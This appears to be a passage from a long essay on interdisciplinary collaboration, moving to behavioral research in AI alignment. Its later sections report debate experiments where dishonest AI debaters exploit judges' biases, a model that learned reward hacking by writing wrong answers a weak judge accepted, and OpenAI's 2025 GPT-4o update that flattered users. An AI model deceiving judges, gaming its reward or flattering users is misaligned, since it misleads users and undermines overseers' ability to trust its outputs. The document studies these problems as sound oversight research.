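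Star and Griesemer call the specimens, maps and forms boundary objects. Such an object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. They describe four types:

| Type | Example from the museum | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The indexed collection of specimens | People take what they need without agreeing on a purpose |
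| Ideal type | The concept of a species | It is vague enough to apply to many particular animals |
| Coincident boundaries | Maps with the same outline of California, showing campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | Each group fills in its own content |
| Standardized form | The form that a collector completed for each animal | Records from distant places stay comparable |

The paper acknowledges that its account favors the people in charge, because the university kept Alexander's and Grinnell's letters in one place, while the collectors' records are scattered. Alexander's authority may also explain part of the museum's success. She approved small expenses and hired and fired the staff, so Grinnell had a determined patron backing his forms.

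Later researchers applied the term to almost anything that two groups interpret differently. Star objected in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that this kept only one of the concept's three parts. People must also need the object for their work, and they must move back and forth between a loose version they share and a precise version for their own use. By this standard, a psychologist's report that engineers file away is not a boundary object, however differently the two professions read it. The prototype of the controllers' screen at Lancaster comes much closer, because the sociologists used it to explain what controllers needed and the programmers used it to decide what to build.

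### Interactional expertise

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and in the late 1990s he noticed that he could join their technical conversations. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise, which means speaking a field's language fluently without being able to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. Collins and Evans argue that someone can learn to understand a practice by talking at length with its practitioners. Reading clear explanations isn't enough, although it may leave a reader feeling well informed.

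They give an example from 2000, when Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO. The detectors were to have arms 4 kilometers long, 100 times as long as those of the 40-meter prototype. Barish said that the prototype had already reduced noise to the required level and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, an arrangement that increases the light in the instrument and that the full-size detectors would need, and it had not. Asked whether a new arrangement could bring new noise, Barish replied, "Of course," though he regarded such noise as a tedious engineering problem, not a fundamental one. Collins was defending a dissatisfied LIGO scientist's position, but he had to know enough to find the gap in Barish's answer.

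Collins and Evans test this kind of fluency with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one. According to the abstracts in Cardiff University's *Publications*, judges could not tell color-blind people from those with normal color vision, presumably because the color-blind had heard others talk about color all their lives. People without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who had it, since they had rarely met any. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in the mid-2000s. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports a test in which a physicist set eight technical questions. Collins's marks were close to the specialists' and markedly better than those of other physicists and sociologists.

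These results show less than they seem to. In the first test of Collins, the organizers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide differences in style. A reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* asked an experimenter in the field, who said mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another specialty would referee a technical paper better than a fluent sociologist. That is a fair objection to letting Collins judge a calculation, but it matters less for a behavioral scientist on an engineering team, who mainly has to notice when the engineers' plans depend on an untested assumption about people.

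Becoming fluent took Collins nearly a decade, however, and he and Evans suspect that the skill decays without regular contact. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) suggests less demanding arrangements. A group can send an ambassador to spend time with the other field and report back on how its members would react to a proposal. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers, whose telescopes they needed to follow up possible detections. A group can also recruit someone who used to work in the other field, which the paper calls referred expertise. Wright Field had done much the same when it employed Julien Christensen, the former navigator.

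They contrast these arrangements with buying a specified product. Someone can install a seismometer near a detector without knowing what the detector is for. But when the Cardiff group hired a software firm to program its imitation games, the researchers expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand their needs. Instead, it delivered only what the contract specified and charged extra for changes. The researchers eventually hired their own programmer, who became part of the team. They concluded that if nobody can fully specify a task at the start, an organization should absorb the expertise "rather than purchase" it.

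### Whom to hire and what to build first

Only Collins and colleagues give explicit advice about hiring. The rest of this table follows from how each account explains cooperation:

| Account | Whom to hire | What to build first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading zones | Specialists in each field, seated together by task | Simple rules or a notation that both sides can calculate with | People apply the rules where they don't hold |
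| Boundary objects | An organizer who knows what each group wants from the project | A common form, collection or prototype | People stop filling in the form properly |
| Interactional expertise | Someone who has changed fields or will spend a long time in the other one | Time for that person to learn, before anyone fixes the task | Everything depends on one person, whose knowledge goes out of date |

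A manager with a small budget might have to choose between starting with a standard form and starting with a person who can find out what information the organization needs. If the organization already knows, as Grinnell did, it can begin with the form and train people to use it. If it doesn't know, a form will only preserve its misunderstandings, so it should begin with the person. A standard complaint form, for example, would probably not have revealed what Suchman saw on video at Xerox.

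A project can fit more than one of these accounts. In the mouse study, Fitts's law served as a common notation, and English brought an engineer's knowledge of the device. In AI alignment, debate could serve as a common experimental task, since computer scientists can vary the AI debaters while psychologists study the human judges.

None of the accounts covers who makes the final decision. A psychologist may speak the engineers' language perfectly, and the engineers may still reject the altimeter the psychologist recommends. The museum's collectors followed Grinnell's rules partly because he could offer money or recognition in return, but a behavioral scientist often can offer neither.

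### Is a service role a defeat?

Behavioral scientists often complain that engineers treat them as a service. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys (2008), in *Logics of interdisciplinarity*, studied three fields over 18 months: environmental and climate research, ethnography in the information technology industry, and collaborations between artists and scientists. They question the common idea that interdisciplinary work means merging two disciplines, and distinguish three modes:

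- In the integrative-synthesis mode, disciplines combine their knowledge in a common framework.
- In the subordination-service mode, one discipline fills a gap in a project whose main questions another has set.
- In the agonistic-antagonistic mode, researchers cross a boundary because they object to how an established discipline sees its subject.

The critical mode can change what a project is about. Barry and colleagues found that some researchers in all three fields aimed to change the objects and relations they studied, not just to make science more accountable or profitable. Suchman's study of the copier fits this description.

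A service role has clear advantages when the client has asked the right question, as in the work on standard cockpits at Wright Field. It can even produce new theory. Schwinger spent the war helping engineers calculate microwave circuits, and the work changed how he approached fundamental physics. But he was free to return to his own questions in 1945, and other physicists were eager for the answers.

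Having researchers answer requests from other offices works badly when the question is wrong, because researchers who depend on those requests can't easily propose a different one. The NRC's researchers, for example, might have learned more by asking which management practices led to accidents than by trying to turn the quality of management into a number.

Criticism is risky too, as Rabinow and Bennett's experience showed. Behavioral scientists can therefore do service work, but they need some time that the client doesn't control and a way to question the assignment. The share of service work also matters. Service was a minority of the work at Wright Field's successor, but it occupied all of the NRC's human factors researchers by 1993.

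### Distance and disciplinary difference

A team that needs several disciplines often has to recruit from several institutions, so it is easy to confuse problems caused by mixing disciplines with problems caused by working across institutions. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined the two separately in *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005). They asked researchers on 62 projects, which the NSF had funded in 1998 and 1999 under a program to encourage interdisciplinary work, how they had coordinated the work and what the results were. Projects with many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with few, but projects that involved more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes.

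Their second study, published in 2007, covered 491 NSF-funded collaborations. Those with more universities again reported fewer outcomes, and they also did less to coordinate their work. Statistically, the lack of coordination accounted for the poorer results. This suggests that these teams might have done better if they had coordinated more, but the analysis doesn't prove it.

Mixing disciplines also has a drawback, at least in large groups. In 2013 Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues reported on 549 research groups, counting their publications and citations before the projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less if the group spanned more disciplines or more institutions. The 2005 study may have missed this because it was much smaller and relied on researchers' own reports. For a company that wants psychologists and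 engineers to work together, the 2013 result favors several small mixed teams over one large one.

All three studies report correlations, and a team may recruit from more universities because its problem is unusually hard. The studies include only projects that had won grants. The number of universities is also an imperfect measure of distance, since two universities in the same city still have separate budgets, calendars and rules.

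Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris gives stronger evidence about the effect of distance itself, because administrators had to move laboratories to wherever there was space. Christian Catalini used these moves in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) and found that laboratories became about three and a half times as likely to collaborate when they were placed together. Separating laboratories that had been neighbors did not reduce their collaboration. Proximity therefore seems to matter most for finding partners. These were science laboratories on one campus, so the size of the effect may differ for psychologists and engineers in a company.

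Official reviews also treat the difficulties separately. COSSA's *NRC Report Offers Guidance on Team Science*, a summary by an American association of social science organizations, lists challenges that the National Research Council identified in 2015, including diverse membership, deep integration of knowledge, large size, geographic dispersion and highly interdependent tasks. The latest review, the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), found limited research on science teams specifically and more on other kinds of teams. It advises organizations to consider a team's size, its members' proximity and how far it must integrate disciplines before adopting a practice. This is reasonable, because a practice that helps two people in one office may be useless to a consortium of 20 universities.

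### Publications, citations and grants

Scientists who cross disciplines may also pay a personal price. In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko studied almost 900 scientists at American research centers and their 32,000 published articles. Their measure of interdisciplinarity took into account how different the combined fields were. Measures of this kind typically use a paper's references and have the form

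D = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, from 0 for unrelated fields to 1 for the same field. The sum covers every pair, including each field with itself. If half of a paper's references are to psychology and half to computer science, and the similarity of the two fields is 0.2, the paper scores 0.4. If neuroscience replaced computer science, with a similarity to psychology of 0.8, the score would be 0.1.

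Scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations. Leahey and colleagues suggest that such work may take longer because people have to learn unfamiliar material and coordinate with one another, or because journals make it harder to publish. The results are correlations, and scientists who choose interdisciplinary work may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Even so, the pattern is awkward for young researchers, because hiring committees can count papers immediately but citations take years to accumulate.

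Interdisciplinary grant proposals face a similar disadvantage. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had to state which fields their project belonged to and in what proportions. The researchers measured how far apart these fields were with a method biologists use to measure how closely the species in a community are related. *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (2016) reports that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after accounting for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

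Unlike most studies of collaboration, this one included the failures. But the result is still a correlation, because the researchers had no independent measure of the proposals' quality. Reviewers may undervalue work outside their own field, which a funder could address by choosing reviewers who know both fields. Interdisciplinary proposals may also be harder to write well, in which case teams might need more time or money for planning.

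A collaboration can require less personal sacrifice if each side gets something that its own profession values, as both Xerox and the researchers did from the mouse experiment. At the Berkeley museum, trappers received cash, amateurs got to take part in science, and Grinnell got his data. Behavioral scientists on a company's salary don't have to compete for grants, but if the company keeps their findings secret, they will have little to show a university when they want to go back.

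## Experiments with people in AI alignment research

In 2019 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, both at OpenAI, publicly asked behavioral scientists to help with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers planned to learn what people want by asking them. Irving and Askell's paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that this would work only if people gave good answers, and that machine learning researchers were not trained to find out whether they would. The two already had a method in mind and wanted experimenters to test it.

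### What the paper proposed

The method was debate, which Irving had proposed with two colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and decides which system gave more true and useful information. The developers train the systems by rewarding the winner over many such debates, much as they would train them to play Go.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought of the passport, but can easily follow the point once a system raises it. Irving and Askell hoped that a liar would usually lose such a debate, because its opponent has a strong incentive to expose the lie.

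Debate should give better answers to a judge who gives up a prejudice when someone points it out. Irving and Askell saw that it could fail with a judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, because that judge would teach the systems to confirm it. They suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether most people were above it.

AI systems could not yet hold such debates in 2019, so they proposed that people play all three parts. IBM's Olympic team had done something similar when a researcher read out the prompts of a voice mail system that did not exist yet. Behavioral scientists could then run the experiments without knowing any machine learning. The task had to meet several conditions:

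| What the task needs | Reason |
|---|---|
| A known correct answer | Researchers must be able to score the judge |
| A plausible wrong answer | Otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is |
| Debaters who know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could just answer the question |
| A full argument too long for the debate | Otherwise one side could prove its case and ignore the other |
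| Some facts the judge can check | Otherwise it is one person's word against another's |
| No "tells", such as a nervous voice | An AI system would not have them |
| Plenty of questions, judges and debaters | Researchers want to compare many versions of debate |
| A connection to known biases, if possible | Debate might reduce a bias or make it worse |
| Realism, if possible | The results are then more likely to apply to real uses of AI |

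Some of these conditions conflict. Experts know more than the judge, for example, but many have little practice at lying, so the honest side might win only because the liar was bad at it. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which a method works in an experiment but would fail with a skilled AI debater.

Irving and Askell asked how well people judge debates without training, whether researchers can identify good judges, whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can learn it. They also asked which kinds of question people answer best, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and whether groups do better than individuals. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals and that brief training improved other people's forecasts. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train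 "superjudges" in the same way. Unlike most scientists, they did not need results that held for everyone, because a developer can train or replace the judges.

### Informal trials at OpenAI

In one early game, two players looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One told the truth about the animal and the other lied. They could draw rectangles and say what was inside them, and at the end each could show the judge a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until a single pixel could show who was right. Irving and Askell did not trust the result because people find it hard to invent details quickly, so a judge could spot the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible.

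A trial with experts failed outright. The debaters argued over whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast without random choices, and BPP contains those it can solve reasonably fast with random choices and a small chance of error. To avoid giving away who was lying, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from a layperson and then showed it to other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been in the room believed the dishonest debater, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater could easily have cleared up but didn't know about.

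In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and the people who read the transcript afterward all identified the honest debater. Two debates among colleagues prove little, and Irving and Askell did not present them as data. But the failed trial illustrates why they wanted help. They had removed one flaw from the experiment but introduced another, and experimental psychologists routinely check that participants have understood the question.

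### A workshop and very few jobs

OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) describes a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati with help from several OpenAI researchers. The participants continued to meet regularly, and OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists to run the experiments full time. The paper suggests that alignment might one day need tens of thousands of judges, and many researchers to train and check them.

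Vael Gates was close to an ideal candidate for the kind of job Irving and Askell's paper described. According to Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021), Gates received a doctorate in computational cognitive science from Berkeley in 2021. Gates's adviser was Tom Griffiths, whom Irving and Askell had consulted for their paper. Gates had run an experiment with thousands of participants and had worked with computer scientists on AI safety. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on July 20, 2022, Gates estimated that between zero and two such jobs opened each year. OpenAI and Ought, a small research organization, had been hiring in 2019. Irving had since moved to DeepMind, which was filling one position.

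An applicant for that post told Gates that the early interviews included questions about neural networks and coding and algorithm problems, but nothing about research with human subjects. This is a secondhand account of one selection process, and Gates's figure was a rough guess with a question mark after it. Gates thought the interview suited the job, which Gates saw as meant for a few experimenters who could already program. Gates also thought many readers had misunderstood the paper's title as an invitation to all social scientists.

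It was sensible for DeepMind to ask about coding, since the new employee would work with machine learning engineers every day. But a company that tests programming first will reject some excellent experimenters before looking at their experiments. The psychologists at Wright Field did not have to qualify as aircraft engineers.

Gates also thought that copying an AI experiment as closely as possible with human participants sounded "not fun", because it was not really about understanding people. Irving and Askell had invited social scientists to suggest experiments of their own, but the main question, whether honesty is the winning strategy in debate, came from machine learning, which left social scientists in something close to a service role.

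OpenAI's plan depended heavily on Irving and Askell, who wrote it and later left. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Askell as the head of the team at Anthropic that works on the character of its models. Irving went to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose alignment team now includes the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris. Google DeepMind has a team for "amplified oversight", its term for helping people supervise capable AI, and its safety researchers include Sophie Bridgers, who trained as a psychologist. Other organizations have therefore taken up the idea, but on a much smaller scale than OpenAI had announced.

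### Debates with human judges, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI ran more debates between people. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on them in 2020, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that credits Irving and Askell for many of its questions, summarizes their findings. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language and changing what they meant when challenged, or by making obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning that contain an error nobody can find.

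Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for the ambiguity. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, which hasn't heard the later objections and so can't adjust its answers to fit them. Experiments with people can't fully test this, because nobody can copy a human debater. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues published a new version of debate that gives the two sides different roles, to deal with obfuscated arguments. This is the clearest example of researchers using what the human experiments found, since people's debates exposed faults in a proposed training method and its designers changed it. But AISI's agenda still lists testing the new version with human participants as future work.

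Researchers at New York University then measured judges' accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues got better results when they gave the debaters the whole story, hid it from the judge and allowed longer exchanges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between people and 74 percent after a consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4, then a leading AI model, did not show this benefit.

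AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4 write 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after these debates, compared with 60 percent without help.

These gains are large, but the debaters could quote from a story that the judge was not allowed to read. A judge who sees the decisive sentence doesn't need to be good at weighing arguments. The experiments therefore show that debate can reveal evidence hidden from the judge, which is useful, but they provide less evidence about whether it helps a judge who has the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

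Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people who already held mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were right 70 percent of the time with debate, which was more often than with consultancy.

### Two larger experiments in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and asked about ten scientific and technical developments that laypeople seldom follow. A participant might have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them. After answering, the participant read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither had any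 privileged text. About half of the people in each group started with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| What happened after the first answer | Correct at first | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argued for an assigned answer (consultancy) | 51% | 49% |
| Two AIs debated | 41% | 58% |
| Two AIs debated, then participants talked in small groups | 52% | 63% after the debate, 62% after the talk |
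| Two AIs debated, then the participant talked with two other AI models | 50% | 54% after the debate, 57% after the talk |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the rise in accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, the only statistically significant change in the table. But those participants began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may only reflect bad luck at the start. The two discussion groups read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. The three gains average about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect.

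The study also bears on two of the questions from 2019, one of which was whether researchers can identify good judges. When people said they were at least 75 percent confident after the debate, they were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all participants. A developer could therefore give confident verdicts more weight, although only about a quarter of verdicts would meet a stricter threshold of 85 percent.

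The other was whether groups do better. Irving and Askell had pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 58 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right 62 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority does worse, at 43 percent. Voting therefore helps only if the debate has made the typical judge right more than half the time. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into votes, the groups were right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 63 percent afterward, or 65 percent when confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges brought no improvement beyond that from the debate.

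The debaters in this study were not trying to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as a system trained to win might. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested that danger directly. Each of their 369 participants read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical style that takes advantage of a known bias:

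- Anchoring, which relies on the influence of whatever people hear first
- Verbosity, which makes an argument longer
- Fallacies, such as misrepresenting the other side's position
- Jargon, which makes an argument sound expert without adding anything to it

In half of these versions, the researchers gave the style to the side that accused the real culprit, and in the other half to the side that accused an innocent suspect. Participants chose a side about 17 percentage points more often when it used one of the styles than when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half that difference, 8.6 points, as the shift toward the side using the style. They had too few participants to show that any single style worked.

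This is good evidence that style can influence the verdict even when the facts stay the same. It doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives, because Liu and colleagues did not test the same tricks in a single persuasive answer with no opponent. They used only four stories, and they kept a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one AI model's verdict, so ordinary debates may contain less effective tricks. However, a developer who rewards debaters for winning will also be selecting the tactics that work.

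The two studies are compatible. Debate helped people by roughly 10 points when the debaters argued plainly, and a one-sided trick moved them by almost as much in either direction. Irving and Askell had warned that judges need to be tested against debaters who are trying to win. No experiment with people has yet used debaters trained hard to win before human judges.

### Who designed the experiments, and what changed

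Machine learning and language researchers designed most of these studies, though some also had other training. Parrish is a linguist, and at least two members of Carro's team came from neuroscience laboratories. Carro's team also modeled its group discussions on a 2018 study of collective judgment. Liu and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, as many psychologists now do, so that they could not choose them after seeing the data. Alignment researchers therefore adopted the methods of behavioral science more easily than they brought in behavioral scientists.

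The experiments have had less effect on how companies train AI. No leading laboratory is publicly known to use debate or similar methods in production. Kenton and colleagues came closest in a 2026 Google DeepMind study. They trained a model through debate and measured the result, but used no human judges.

In their version, one copy of the model solves a mathematics problem and another criticizes the solution. A weaker AI model reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the answer is right. If six of the eight favor the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, not in this training.

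When the same weak judge graded solutions without a critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, which engineers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer. The model's best score on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The two-point improvement is small, but it closed 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers, and the score did not fall with further training.

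The critic could write at most 150 words. Without this limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. For one AI judge, this partly answers the 2019 question about which rules make debates easier to judge. The researchers fixed the problem by observing their own system and did not need a psychologist's help. They also admit that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a good objection properly.

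### Did AI make human participants unnecessary?

A simple explanation for the shortage of jobs is that AI models took over the work. Irving and Askell expected models to replace the human debaters eventually, but intended the judge to stay human. Researchers have since replaced many of the judges too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as "stand-ins for human judges". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did the same for questions with checkable answers.

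Competition from AI participants can't be the whole explanation, because there were few jobs before that competition began. Gates counted almost none in July 2022. Anthropic published its well-known method of training a model on another model's feedback that December, and the studies with AI judges came later. A more likely reason for the early shortage is that debate was still one speculative method among several, and few organizations were working on it.

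Substitution probably does help explain why demand stayed low afterward, because AI judges are cheap and available at any hour. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. Training requires a verdict on every attempt a model makes, and Google DeepMind's researchers collected eight verdicts each time. Nobody could recruit enough people to do that, so even a laboratory that highly valued human judgment would have to use a model for most verdicts.

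Whether AI judges are good substitutes depends on what they are replacing. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people did better than AI judges under every arrangement. After debate, people were right 88 percent of the time and AI judges 76 percent. A year later, Rahman and colleagues told AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time and the human participants 70.1 percent.

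A developer who only wants accurate verdicts should prefer the judge with the higher score. But an imitation that scores eight points higher than the people it imitates is a poor tool for finding out where people go wrong, because it doesn't make their mistakes. An AI company that tested its oversight on such judges could easily overestimate how well its human staff would do.

Carro and colleagues found a similar mismatch between AI judges and people. Without instructions about what to believe, the AI judges already answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. The researchers then told some of them to hold a false belief, to make them more like the mistaken human participants. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterward, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to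 20 percent. Among the human participants, debate corrected many more beliefs than it made wrong. The instructions may have been part of the problem, since they asked the model both to keep to its assigned view and to change it for a good enough reason. Even so, researchers who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how debate affects people.

Liu and colleagues used AI judges more cautiously. Six models acted as simulated participants and screened the manipulated debates before any person saw them. This saved money on debates that were unlikely to work, and the main result still came from people. But such a screen will discard any trick that fools only people.

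### Calls for a wider social science

Irving and Askell named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant fields, and neuroscience and law as related ones. They did not name anthropology or sociology, and the experiments they described required only people who could test individual judgment. They also discussed the values of one person rather than a group because they considered this hard enough already.

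Several later authors think the subject is larger than that. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" among five obstacles to human supervision, along with biased judgment, limited attention, difficulty imagining alternatives and lack of expertise. Irving, a co-author, has therefore broadened his own proposal. Several of the same people organized a workshop for cognitive scientists in 2026. Their plan for it, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, asks how people's values change as they use AI, which a 15-minute experiment can't answer. It also says that cognitive science has so far had "a limited role" in how companies develop the most advanced systems. The organizers were trying to recruit colleagues and had reason to stress the opportunity, but the record of jobs and training methods supports them.

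Other researchers object to treating a person's preference as something already there to collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. Wu's experiment, in which raters defended choices they had not made, is a good reason to take it seriously. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop relying on fixed records of preferences and study how people and AI systems work together over time. This approach is closer to Suchman's study of the copier than to a debate experiment, because problems may arise during the work rather than in any single judgment.

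These critics have identified questions that the 2019 program could not answer, but the answers would be hard to use in training. An engineer can put a judge's verdict directly into a training run, while a finding about how a team's values shift over a year has no obvious place there. Irving and Askell kept their proposal narrow partly so that machine learning researchers could use the results, yet even those results have hardly affected how companies train their models. A broader program will need people inside the laboratories who can decide what to do with its findings.

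## Behavioral teams in AI companies and government institutes

By 2025, large AI companies employed people to study how their models treat users and how that treatment affects users, and the British government had researchers doing similar work. These groups' influence depended on their access to data on real use, their say before a release, their freedom to publish, and their protection from reorganization.

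### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The company explained how the update had passed its checks in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

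| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
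| Expert testing | The judgment of experienced model designers who had spent a long time with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in this round of expert testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. Managers therefore had to weigh a vague unease against good figures, and they relied on the figures. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The testers' observation about the model's behavior was correct, though OpenAI does not describe them as behavioral scientists.

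The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that had helped to cause it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In simplified form, the model learns to give answers with a high total score:

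R = (1 − w) × M + w × U

Here M is the score from the main signal, U is the score from users' ratings, and w is the weight of those ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on M and 0.5 on U, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weight can reverse what the model learns. Users whose ratings teach a model to flatter them will probably also prefer that model in an A/B test.

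OpenAI's staff gave other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then head of the company's Model Behavior team, as saying that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

### Did the new release rules hold?

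OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The most important change was a rule that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a release. Testers' impressions, such as a remark that a model seemed "slightly off", could justify blocking it even when the A/B test looked good. But OpenAI did not say who could block a release or how strong the impression had to be.

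The tests did become part of OpenAI's work. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, repeats the company's figures for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to less than 6 percent. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the tests and the figures don't cover the models it has released since.

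The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September some users complained that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but a reporter who ran five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion. In October the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict covers more than flattery, but it suggests that a product can fail an outside review after passing OpenAI's own.

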